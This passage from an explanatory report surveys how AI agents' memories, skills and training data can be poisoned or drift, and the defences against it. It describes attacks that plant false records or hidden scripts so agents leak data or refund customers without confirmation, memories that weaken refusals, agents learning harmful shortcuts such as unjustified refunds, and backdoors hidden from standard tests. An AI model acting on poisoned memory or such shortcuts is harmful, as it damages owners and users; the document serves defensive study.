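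Kate can correct the agent afterwards. A language model checks whether her reply contains a personal preference, so that replies like "thank you" aren't saved, and condenses any preference into a short note. If an existing note is similar enough, the model rewrites it to include the new information. Otherwise, it adds a new note. "Likes Coke" might become "likes Coke, but tea when sleepy", and later "likes Coke, but coffee when sleepy". The system keeps each user's notes separate.

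The researchers also estimate how many mistakes such an agent makes. Suppose a user's preferences change K times over T tasks, and a fraction γ of requests are ambiguous. The agent asks up to k questions about each ambiguous request, and each question divides the remaining possibilities evenly among m answers. If the agent also corrects its notes after the first mistake following each change, the expected number of mistakes grows no faster than

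K + γT/mᵏ.

With three yes-or-no questions, m = 2 and k = 3, so the chance of error on an ambiguous request is at most one in eight. An agent that never accepts corrections can make a number of mistakes proportional to T, because it cannot discover that a note is out of date. The estimate assumes the user notices each mistake and gives an accurate correction.

Liang and colleagues tested this with 40 simulated users for household tasks and 20 for online shopping. The agents learned each user's preferences and took a test. The preferences then changed, and the agents could learn again before a second test. The table gives the percentage of tasks they completed correctly.

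| Agent | Household, first test | Household, after the change | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Accepts corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Does both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

After users' preferences changed, the agent that only asked questions did worse on household tasks than the agent with no memory. Its old notes made requests seem unambiguous, so it stopped asking and kept acting on outdated preferences. On shopping tasks, it still did far better than the agent with no memory, so the harm from outdated notes depends on the task.

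### From a remark to an instruction

When an agent condenses a conversation or web page into a note, it can lose who said something and the circumstances in which it applied. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's web page that says most customers pay small invoices automatically, and saves the note "small invoices: pay automatically". A week later, it retrieves the note alongside the user's own preferences. Nothing shows that the note came from the supplier, so the model treats it as a fact about how this user handles invoices. When asked to deal with the month's bills, the agent pays them without checking. It has followed the supplier's remark as an instruction, although the supplier may not have intended to influence any agent.

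An attacker can do the same thing on purpose. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that put rule-like text into an agent's long-term memory, where it can affect tasks long after the original page or message is gone. A single post on a forum such as Moltbook could enter the memories of many agents this way. Liang and colleagues' system avoids part of the problem because it writes notes only from the user's answers and corrections.

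### Poisoning a live agent's files

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested how much damage planted files can do in OpenClaw, the agent that runs on its owner's computer. They divide its persistent state into three kinds:

- Knowledge is the memory file, which holds facts, preferences and habits that the agent has learned.
- Identity covers the files that describe the agent's character, its owner and its operating rules.
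- Capability means skills, which combine written instructions with scripts.

OpenClaw loads its persistent files into the model's context at the start of each session. But scripts inside skills can run on the computer without the model reading them.

The researchers ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's files. They controlled all the accounts and kept Stripe in test mode, so no real money moved. They designed 12 scenarios, six that leaked private data, such as a passport scan, and six that did something hard to undo, such as refunding customers or permanently deleting emails. They tested each scenario with clean files and then with one kind of state poisoned. In most poisoned cases, they planted the poisoned content in one session and sent the request that relied on it in another. This gave 88 cases for each of four models, and they ran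 every case five times.

Their attack success rate is the percentage of cases in which the agent carried out the harmful act without asking for confirmation. They checked for outside evidence of the act, such as an email arriving at the chosen address. If the agent refused or asked a question, the attack counted as a failure.

| Poisoned state | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
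|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean files) | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

Poisoned knowledge made harmful acts look routine. The agent normally asked before refunding a batch of customers, but it went ahead without asking when its memory falsely recorded such refunds as usual practice. Poisoned identity files made an outsider's address look like one the owner trusted.

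The capability average combines two very different results. Opus 4.6 carried out the harmful act in 3.3% of cases when the planted content was in a skill's written instructions, but in 100% of cases when it was in a script. The model never read the harmful part of the script, so its caution didn't help. The knowledge average also combines two kinds of attack, because half of them planted the false record in the current conversation instead of the memory file. The conversation attacks succeeded 70% of the time, which, given the average, implies about 79% for attacks through the memory file.

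The researchers wrote the false records, sent them to the agent as direct messages, and installed the harmful skills themselves. The results show what such records and skills can do once they are in place, and that these models usually accept false records from someone who can message them. They don't measure how often an attacker could plant either one through an email or a web page.

Wang, Tu and colleagues also told the agents to be cautious about editing their knowledge and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval. The success rate for planting harmful changes fell from an average of 87% to 5%, but the agents also made at most 13.2% of legitimate changes, down from 100%. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between safety and the ability to learn. If an owner had been available to approve changes, more of the legitimate ones might have gone through, but the owner would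 also have had to recognise the harmful ones.

Adding a security checklist as a skill worked better than adding safety facts or rules to the other files. With Sonnet 4.5, it reduced the success rate of knowledge attacks to 17.5% and of identity attacks to 9.2%. Capability attacks still succeeded 63.8% of the time, because a checklist for the model doesn't control what a hidden script does.

### When harmless memories weaken refusals

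Memories can weaken an agent's safeguards even when they are true and nobody planted them. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, gave five models the conversation histories of ten fictional users, on topics such as hobbies, jobs and plans. Five memory systems stored the conversations and retrieved three memories for each new request. The requests came from existing tests of harmful behaviour. A judge model decided whether each reply gave harmful help, and it agreed with human reviewers on 96.3% of 160 sampled replies.

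| Model | Harmful replies without memory | With memory, across the five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

The paper's headline increases of 15.8% to 243.7% are relative to each model's rate without memory. The largest is DeepSeek's rise from 9.0% to 30.9%.

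Guo and colleagues call this effect intent legitimation: personal background leads the model to treat a harmful request as if it had an innocent reason. In one example, a user asked how to alter a pottery kiln so that it could melt identifying marks off metal. GPT-4o-mini refused when it had no memories of the user. When it had memories of the user hiking, cycling and camping, its reply described the request as an intense project and began to offer advice. In Qwen3-8B, retrieved memories also shifted the model's internal activity on harmful requests towards its activity on harmless ones.

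The researchers argue that memories do the most harm when they relate to the request. They added conversations about themes such as money worries or loneliness, and harmful replies increased mainly on related subjects. But the memories in the kiln example had nothing to do with kilns, so this can't explain every case. The versions without memory had no other text in its place, so some of the increase may come from the prompt being longer and more personal when memory was included. Giving the model another user's memories would help separate these explanations.

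Some memory systems also keep an explicit profile of the user's personality. With GPT-4o-mini, adding this profile raised the rate of harmful replies from 28.1% to 33.6% in LDAgent and from 28.7% to 35.4% in MemOS. On requests about self-harm, the rate rose from 20.3% to 27.0% in LDAgent and from 21.8% to 33.0% in MemOS. The overall average may understate the risk to people in distress, because an assistant is likely to have stored sensitive details about users who have confided in it.

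Guo and colleagues reduced the problem by having the model identify risky memories and write itself a reminder not to use them to justify a harmful request. With GPT-4o-mini and MemOS, the share of harmful replies fell from 28.7% to 19.6%. That is below the 23.1% rate without any memory, so the reminder probably countered the effect of the memories and also made the model more cautious in general. The researchers tested only single replies from agents without tools, so it is unclear how often memories would lead an agent to take a harmful action.

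### When past success teaches a harmful shortcut

An agent can also pick up bad habits from its own work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) identifies four ways an agent can become less safe while trying to improve itself: retraining its model, adding to its memory, creating or adopting tools, and changing its workflow (the arrangement of steps it follows).

In one memory experiment, a customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds. It saved what it had done and how each customer had responded, then retrieved similar cases when serving new ones. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its rate of unsafe answers was stable until round 60, then rose suddenly. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds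 with high ratings.

This is the kind of drift that Chen and colleagues describe in agents that keep whatever worked. Ratings cause a similar problem in training, but each rating is usually one among thousands, whereas this agent could retrieve a single case and immediately copy it. The timing of the change is less certain than the graph suggests, because with only ten test requests, each answer moves the rate by ten percentage points.

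A larger test used 40 hand-written cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent memories of past successes that favoured a shortcut, then a new request where the shortcut would harm the user or the business. In the medical example, the agent had succeeded by reassuring patients, so it told someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Across seven leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agents chose the harmful option 71.8% of the time on average, and never did so without the memories. Since the researchers wrote the memories to make the shortcut attractive, the rate measures how easily such memories mislead a model, not how often an agent would accumulate them. Telling the agents to use memories only for reference reduced the rate to 51.4%.

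Changes to tools and workflows also made agents less safe. Agents created or reused tools unsafely in an average of 65.5% of test cases. In a coding system, automatic optimisation added a step that chose the best of three answers. The step tended to pick more detailed answers, including harmful ones, and the system's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

Retraining had a similar effect. Every model that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe after training on tasks it had generated itself, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. Safety declined gradually over the 200 training steps they tracked, whereas the change in the refund experiment was sudden.

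### Stored state and weights compared

The practical differences between stored state and weights depend on how a company sets up its agents. The table describes the usual case.

| | Stored state | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One user, or everyone who shares the memory, skill or instruction | Everyone who uses that version of the model, unless each user has a private adapter |
| Inspection | People can read notes and scripts and compare them with earlier copies | People can't read a learned fact or habit in the numbers, so they have to test the model's behaviour |
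| Deletion | Removing an entry takes seconds, but copies and summaries may remain | The company has to restore an earlier version, retrain or use approximate unlearning |
| Speed of attack | Planted content can take effect in the same session or the next one | Planted content takes effect after the next training run and release |

Reading an agent's notes reveals only some faults. Someone checking its memory could spot an invented habit of refunding customers, but would have no reason to remove notes about hiking and camping. The refund record in the experiment by Shao and colleagues was also true. Testers have to run the agent with its accumulated memory to find faults like these. They should also repeat the tests when the company changes the model, because the same planted record can affect two models very differently.

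The difference in speed can also be small, since OpenClaw-RL changes the weights while people are using the agent. Stored state still has the advantage that a company can switch it off immediately while it investigates.

### Why deleting a memory can fail

Deleting a memory often removes only one copy of the information. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) notes that some memory systems keep the original conversation, facts extracted from it and a compressed summary. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) notes that saved outputs and skills can also remain in use after someone corrects or deletes the source.

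In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) used invented secret codes to test whether agents could still reveal deleted information. An agent saved a code and made a summary, and the researchers then deleted the original record. When asked for the code, Qwen2.5-7B gave it correctly in about two thirds of cases. Agents that had never received the code never produced it. The code's survival isn't surprising, because the summary copied the records word for word. In a harder test, searching the memory for the complete code would have found nothing, because only its three parts remained, in separate notes, along with a rule for combining them. Three small models still reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases.

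The agents stopped revealing the codes when the researchers removed every summary based on the deleted record and rebuilt the summaries from the remaining records. This required a complete list of the records used in each summary, which a real system may not have, especially if a model has rewritten the information several times.

An agent in the middle of a task also has copies of saved information in its plans and in cached calculations that the model reuses. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, found that deleting the saved record made no difference to how often such an agent revealed the information. Telling the agent to forget appeared to work when they asked once, but the information came out when they asked in six different ways. When they removed the information from the source text, the agent never repeated the exact words, but in 80% of trials it still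 acted on a preference that the user had withdrawn, because its own summary had paraphrased it.

Their solution is to return the agent to its state just before it received the information and replay everything that followed without it. If the information arrived at step τ of a session with T steps, the agent has to repeat

T − τ + 1

steps. For information that arrived at step 90 of 100, that means 11 steps instead of the whole session. This worked as well as a full restart in their tests and needed up to nine times less recalculation. But it requires detailed records of the session, and replaying a session can't recall an email that the agent has already sent. An agent with access to the internet or a database may also find the information again, as *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) points out.

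None of these methods affects a model that a company has already trained on the memory. That model may repeat the information to an agent whose memory is empty, and the agent may save it again. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that stops an agent from saving the exact text it was told to delete, but a paraphrase or even a change in capitalisation would get past it. If the company retrains the model but leaves a summary of the information in the training logs, the next version can learn it again.

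## Controls on data before training

Keeping a bad example out of the training data is easier than removing its influence from a trained model. Before training, a company can check where each example came from, who supplied it, what it contains, and how much of the data comes from any one person or site.

### Permission and provenance

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it. For a rated conversation, a useful record includes an account number, the date, the model that wrote the answer, the user's consent setting at the time and every later edit. The company can then exclude data from users who have since opted out. If it discovers months later that someone used an account to plant false answers, it can find everything that came from that account, including rewritten versions that a text search would miss.

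In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and international partners published joint guidance called *AI Data Security*. According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, the guidance concentrates on three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift (here, changes in the data itself over time). The first of its ten steps is to verify that sources are reliable and accurate. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies, the defence industry and operators of critical infrastructure to read the guidance, but following it is not a condition for releasing a model. NIST's taxonomy gives developers common terms for attacks and countermeasures but sets no threshold that a dataset has to meet.

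Good records help a company exclude files that someone has swapped, material it has no permission to use, and data that nobody can trace, but they don't show that a statement is true. A planted Reddit comment about a non-existent restaurant would have an accurate record, because it really was posted on Reddit. Records that link accounts to conversations are also sensitive. A company can make them less so by replacing names with random numbers, which still allow it to limit how much each user contributes.

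Graf and colleagues suggest three ways to use provenance on web pages, but didn't test them. A developer could separate comments from the main text and filter them more strictly, give less weight to pages that allow comments without an account, or compare two crawls of the same page and treat new comments as riskier. An attacker with an account would get past the second measure, and one who commented before the earlier crawl would get past the third.

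### Account checks

Account checks make it harder for one person to pose as many. A platform can require a login, limit how fast an account posts, or ask for payment or proof of identity. If only paying subscribers' ratings counted and a subscription cost $20 a month, 40 accounts would cost an attacker $800 a month. That would deter a prankster but not a company that wants an agent to recommend its product. The company training the agent would also lose the ratings of free users.

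Brach and colleagues found that the most active accounts on Moltbook each wrote up to about 5,000 posts in 12 days, roughly 2% of all posts in the dataset. About 40% of accounts exceeded ten posts an hour, so a limit at that rate would restrict a large part of the site, though it would affect few people on an ordinary forum.

Brach and colleagues also cite analyses suggesting that a large fraction of Moltbook's accounts may share one network origin. A developer could treat such accounts as a single source, but this would also count separate people as one when they share a network address, as students in one residence or customers of one mobile operator can. An attacker who rents connections in different places would avoid the check.

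### Duplicates and coordination

Software can easily remove exact copies, but this does little against planted comments. When Graf and colleagues added a deduplication filter, just as many planted comments survived, because the filter compared whole documents and the same comment can appear on many different pages.

A developer can look for similar wording instead of identical text, but an attacker loses little by rephrasing. Hillel and colleagues used votes to plant false answers. In open-ended tests, varying the wording of their requests worked better than using a single wording, by about 2.5 percentage points.

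Coordination is easier to detect in the behaviour of accounts than in their text. For example, forty accounts might open in the same week, rate answers about the same obscure company and always vote the same way, even though no single rating looks suspicious. Checking account behaviour will miss an attacker who opens accounts over several months and also submits ordinary ratings from each.

It can also flag honest people who are reacting to the same event. After an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users, a burst of similar thumbs-down votes could look like a campaign, and automatic deletion would remove the feedback the company most needs. A person should therefore review flagged feedback before the company deletes it.

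### Content filters

Keyword lists and classifiers remove abuse, leaked passwords and obvious spam, but they work less well on material that looks normal. Brach and colleagues attribute much of the commenting in Moltbook's financial communities to spam and self-advertising, yet the spam, blocklist and length filters they applied to Moltbook removed less than 0.01% of the text fields.

Filters for writing quality don't check facts. In one test by Graf and colleagues, a page passed with a quality score almost 300 times the minimum for its topic, even though it contained a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. A stronger model could reject that claim, but it might not know whether a small local business exists. Reading the text also doesn't help when the text itself has no fault, as when a model repeats correct advice in the wrong setting or learns another model's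 traits from lists of numbers.

A poison detector looks for signs of an attack, such as examples that differ from the rest of the data. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after training. The two papers it cites for removing suspicious examples before training date from 2018, well before companies trained chatbots on users' votes. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) describe earlier defences for language models as largely heuristic, meaning they may work in tests but come with no guarantee.

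A detector's value depends on both how much poisoned data it catches and how often it flags honest data. Suppose it catches 90% of planted ratings and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 200 of 2,000 ratings are planted, it flags 180 planted ratings and 18 honest ones, so most of its alarms are correct. If the same 200 are planted among a million ratings, it still flags 180 of them, but also almost 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. It misses 20 planted ratings in both cases. Recent public tests that report both rates on preference or fine-tuning data are hard to find. Until there are more, a company has to measure the rates itself by adding harmless test examples to its own data.

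### Rewriting the text

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether this also removes poison. For each kind of attack, they planted text in at least 250 documents that had already passed the quality filters. GPT-4o-mini then paraphrased every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What the researchers looked for afterwards | Documents in which it remained |
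|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | The trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeat of the question | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A trigger with a harmful answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Same | The harmful answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed almost all the unnatural text, because a paraphrase doesn't preserve random characters or exact repetition. About two-thirds of the planted claims remained, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. Rewriting also removed most of the third attack's triggers, which should disable the backdoor, but it left most of the harmful answers in the data.

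Rewriting may still weaken planted claims by changing their layout. Only 34.3% of the rewritten documents kept the planted claim's question-and-answer format. In the researchers' training experiments, text in that format still shifted the largest model's preference by 2.2 percentage points after fine-tuning, while the same kind of text without labels had no lasting effect. The researchers did not report training a model on the rewritten documents, so the effect on its behaviour is unknown.

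Rewriting takes a lot of compute because a model has to process every paragraph. It also removes the slang and informal style that may be the reason for collecting social media posts. If the rewriting model has a fault, it can introduce that fault into the whole dataset.

### Limits per user and per source

A cap doesn't require the company to recognise bad data. Suppose that a training set has 2,000 ratings and one user supplied 200 of them, or 10%. The company now accepts no more than five ratings per user, and none of the honest users had given more than five. The attacker's share falls to

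5 / (1,800 + 5) ≈ 0.28%.

The attacker needs 40 accounts to place 200 ratings again. How well a cap works therefore depends on account checks, which determine how much those accounts cost.

Keeping an attacker's share of the data low may not be enough protection, because the number of planted examples mattered more than their share in experiments by Hillel and colleagues and by Souly and colleagues. Under this cap, 20 accounts could supply the 100 ratings that were enough to plant false financial news in a model, as measured by multiple-choice tests. If the company collected ten times as many honest ratings, the share of an attacker with 40 accounts would fall from 10% to about 1.1%, but the model would still train on all 200 planted ratings. The company should therefore also limit how many examples can push the model towards the same answer on one obscure subject. The model would then learn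 more slowly about subjects that really are new.

A cap can also make an attack stronger if honest users are more active than the attacker's accounts. Suppose the 1,800 honest ratings came from 60 people who each gave 30. A cap of five per account leaves only 300. An attacker with 40 accounts still supplies 200 ratings, which are now 40% of the data instead of 10%. Before choosing a cap, a company should check how many ratings its honest users normally give. With many users, a cap may do little harm, since Jin and colleagues got better results by spreading the data over many users.

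Limits on websites work the same way, but the company has to decide what counts as one source. If it treats a whole social network as a single source, the limit does not stop one person from supplying most of the posts from that network.

### Human sampling and China's 5% rule

People can recognise a strange pattern that nobody has written a filter for, but they can read only a small part of a large dataset. China has made random sampling part of a national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Before collecting data from a source, such as a domain name, a data supplier or an open dataset, a company must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. It must sample the data again after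 collection, and may not train on the source if the share is above 5%. People or software can check the samples.

The company must also filter all its training data. In the standard's reference method for assessing the result, people check at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and 98% must pass. The company must also keep collection records for data it gathers itself and authorisation records for anything users typed in. A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), took effect on the same day and has separate requirements for pre-training and fine-tuning data.

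These thresholds limit the general level of objectionable content, but they are far too loose to stop a small, targeted attack. Suppose 250 of a source's million posts are planted. That is 0.025%, or one two-hundredth of the permitted share. A random sample of 4,000 posts would contain one planted post on average, and none 37% of the time. Even if a reviewer recognised one, the data would still pass, because the 96% threshold allows 160 failures. Some planted text, such as praise for an invented restaurant, might not fit any of the standard's categories.

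The rule for sources also sets no minimum sample size. If 6% of a site's posts are objectionable and a company checks only 100, the site will pass about 44% of the time.

Sampling works better on a small set of ratings. If 200 of 2,000 are planted, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer still has to recognise it, which may mean checking whether an obscure claim is true. A company can improve its chances of finding planted ratings by taking extra samples from new accounts and from subjects that suddenly attract many ratings.

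Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who translated the standard, are unsure whether the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release new models.

### Partition and vote

Some planted examples will get past every check. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduces a way to limit their effect. The method divides the training data into separate groups and trains one model on each. To label a new picture, every model votes, and the label with the most votes wins. Each example's group depends only on its own content, so an attacker who adds examples can't change which groups other people's examples are in.

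An added example enters only one group and can therefore change only one vote. (Altering an existing example can change two, because the new version may belong in a different group.) Suppose that 70 models vote for one label and 30 for another. Each changed vote can take one from the leader and give one to its rival. After 19 changes, the leader is still ahead by 51 to 49, so 19 planted examples cannot alter the result, whatever they contain. Twenty could produce a tie. With n₁ votes for the winner and n₂ for the runner-up, the result is safe against k planted examples if

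n₁ − n₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data.

The guarantee requires training each model on less data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of ten kinds of object. The last column gives the number of added or removed training pictures at which half of the test pictures were still certain to get the right label.

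| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Digits are simple enough that each model can learn them from about 50 pictures. On CIFAR-10, dividing the data further made the models so inaccurate that the vote became easier to overturn.

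The method is poorly suited to large generative models. Developers can't afford to train hundreds of them from scratch, and each would be trained on only a fraction of the text. Voting on text is also harder than voting on ten labels. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so models that agree on the substance may still vote for different wordings. If they vote on one token at a time, a single changed token affects everything that follows.

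Ghitu and Wicker reduced the computation needed for training by starting from one small pretrained model and training only LoRA adapters. They divided 50,000 examples of tool use among 500 adapters. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or about 0.5% of the data, to make the agent choose a different valid tool call. The agent chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. But an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 when one graphics processor ran the adapters in turn, and running them all at once would require far more hardware.

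The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. If someone had already poisoned the shared pretrained model, all 500 adapters could have that fault and vote for the same wrong output.

Guarantees for ordinary prose are much weaker. With 20 models trained on preference data, simple voting guaranteed only about the first six tokens of an answer against one changed example, and half a token or less against nine changed examples. Ghitu and Wicker also developed a less demanding guarantee, that an attacker cannot make the models produce one particular harmful text. For single requests, this held for 20 to 25 tokens against one changed example and for 8 or 9 tokens against nine.

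The method did better against an actual attack than these figures suggest. The researchers altered 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen company, person or subject. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the vote of 20. The vote reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons, although there were far more planted examples than the guarantee covers. This may be because each model saw only about a twentieth of the planted examples.

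A company could put all the ratings from a user account in the same group, instead of assigning each rating separately. An attacker with one account could then change only one vote, however many ratings they gave, but with 40 accounts they could still change up to 40 votes.

### Who loses from strict filtering

Each filter also removes some acceptable text, and the losses may fall mainly on certain groups. The pipeline that Graf and colleagues used keeps a page only if a classifier gives it more than a 65% chance of being English. A page in a dialect, or one that mixes English with another language, may score lower than standard English. Suppose three filters in a row each reject 10% of good posts in a dialect but only 2% of other good posts. About 73% of the good dialect posts would remain, compared with 94% of the others. An agent trained on the remaining posts would have fewer examples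 of how those speakers write and what they ask for.

Keyword filters can also remove complaints about abuse. Someone who reports a racist insult may quote it, and a filter that looks only for the word will remove the report. Rules that exclude a whole source can do more damage. If 6% of the posts on a minority group's forum are attacks by outsiders, China's rule would exclude the other 94% as well.

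The definition of harmful content can also be political. China's standard lists content that harms the national image or undermines social stability alongside terrorism and pornography. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a draft of the companion standard, the translators point out that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A company that followed such a rule perfectly would produce an agent with less knowledge of dissenting views. China's main standard tests whether finished models refuse too many acceptable questions, including questions about China's political system. But its pass rates for training data are based only on the bad material that remains, so they give companies no reason to remove less good material.

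Filtering can remove useful criticism even without a political rule. A reward model may give a low score to an answer that bluntly tells a user their plan is dangerous, and a company that filters by that score removes examples that could have made the agent less flattering. Removing all offensive text also has a drawback. Li, Chen and colleagues found that including some 4chan posts in a small model's pretraining data made its abusive output easier to reduce later.

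A company can measure these losses by having people, including some who know the dialects and communities concerned, read a sample of what its filters rejected. It can then compare the share of wrongly rejected posts between groups, and change a filter that treats one group much worse. It can label criticism and offensive material and decide how to use them in training, instead of deleting them. For example, it might keep an insult out of the examples the agent imitates but use it to train a classifier.

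## Controls during training and before release

Filters miss some bad data, and even data with no visible fault can change an agent in unwanted ways. A developer can also limit how much the weights change during training, and decide afterwards whether to release the new version.

### Mixing in safety examples

One way to limit unwanted change is to add examples of good behaviour to the training data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared this with other methods while fine-tuning open models on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. They added ordinary requests with good answers, in amounts from 1% to 50%. Randomly chosen examples reduced emergent misalignment only moderately and made more of the models' answers incoherent.

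Choosing the examples carefully worked better. The researchers took several deliberately misaligned models and one well-behaved model, and measured how well each predicted a good answer. They scored each example as

s = (L_mis − L_good) / (L_good + ε).

L is the average negative log-probability per token, so a higher L means a worse prediction. L_mis is L averaged over the misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that keeps very low values of L_good from dominating the ranking. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, which made the models' answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers removed them. Using the remaining high-scoring examples gave the best overall results of the methods they compared.

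Mixing harmless examples into the training data can also hide misalignment from standard tests. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80% were harmless and 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its TruthfulQA score did not change. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. When a user asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3% were misaligned. The harmless and poisonous recipes differed mainly in whether they contained fish, so the model learned to behave differently around that subject.

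Adding the good examples afterwards didn't solve the problem either. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary good examples could pass the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the code data. Safety examples therefore need to cover the same settings as the bad data, as Bakman and colleagues found with their 50 examples about privacy. A developer who doesn't know what is wrong with a feed can't be sure of choosing the right examples.

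*Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no separate set of safety examples. During fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each training request, and a judge model scores them for safety. The scores get more weight in training when they are low or vary a lot. If all the answers score badly, the model learns to decline the request. The researchers report fewer harmful and invented answers without a loss on the main task. But the judge scores only answers to the training requests, so it would miss a fault that appears on other subjects.

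### Penalising distance from the original model

A developer can also add a penalty that grows as the model's answers move away from those of the original. Training then minimises

L = L_task + λ D_KL.

L_task is the usual loss on the new examples. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, the same measure of distance KTO uses. The developer chooses the strength of the penalty, λ. With a LoRA adapter, the developer can get the original model's probabilities by switching the adapter off, without loading a second model.

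In the toy model that advises people to keep or delete recordings, the penalty reduces the unwanted change only by also reducing the change the developer wanted. Without a penalty, training raises the survey answer from 50% to 95% "keep" and the smart-home figure from 12% to 37%. With λ = 1, the survey answer reaches only about 78% and the smart-home figure 20%. With λ = 10, the figures are 55% and 13%.

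This happens because the penalty applies to the survey question. If the developer instead measured the distance on the smart-home question, the model could still learn the survey answer through the weight that applies only to research. But the developer would have to know in advance that the smart-home answer needed protecting.

Kaczér and colleagues measured the distance on the training data. The penalty was effective against emergent misalignment, but the models did poorly on an invented arithmetic task that required very different answers from the original model's. It also kept them from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the data. The researchers consider that a drawback, since a provider's customers may want to train unusual but fairly harmless behaviour, but it would help a company worried about a poisoned feed.

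DPO also penalises distance from a reference model, with the strength of the penalty set by β. Plaut used β values of 0.05 and 0.1 in the experiments where agents kept 84% of their safety gains through later helpfulness training. In that second stage, the reference model was the safety-trained agent, not the original unsafe model. He didn't test training without the penalty, so it's unclear how much it contributed to this result. Across all his training set-ups, safer agents tended to be less helpful, with a straight line accounting for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training for safety and helpfulness at once gave a result near the same line, even though the data included transcripts that scored well on both.

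The choice of original model matters even more for a data feed, because small changes can add up over a year if each monthly update is penalised only for its distance from the previous month's version. Measuring every update against the same original model prevents this, but it also holds back changes that the company wants to keep. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which misalignment spread again after a little training without the penalty, so the company can't safely skip the penalty for some updates.

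### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting involves naming the unwanted trait during training. A developer who has to train on code that may be insecure adds an instruction to every example saying that the assistant writes insecure code, then removes the instruction before release. The instruction makes the bad code less surprising, as the stated reasons did in Betley and colleagues' control data. Tan and colleagues found that the method works only if the instruction fits the trait.

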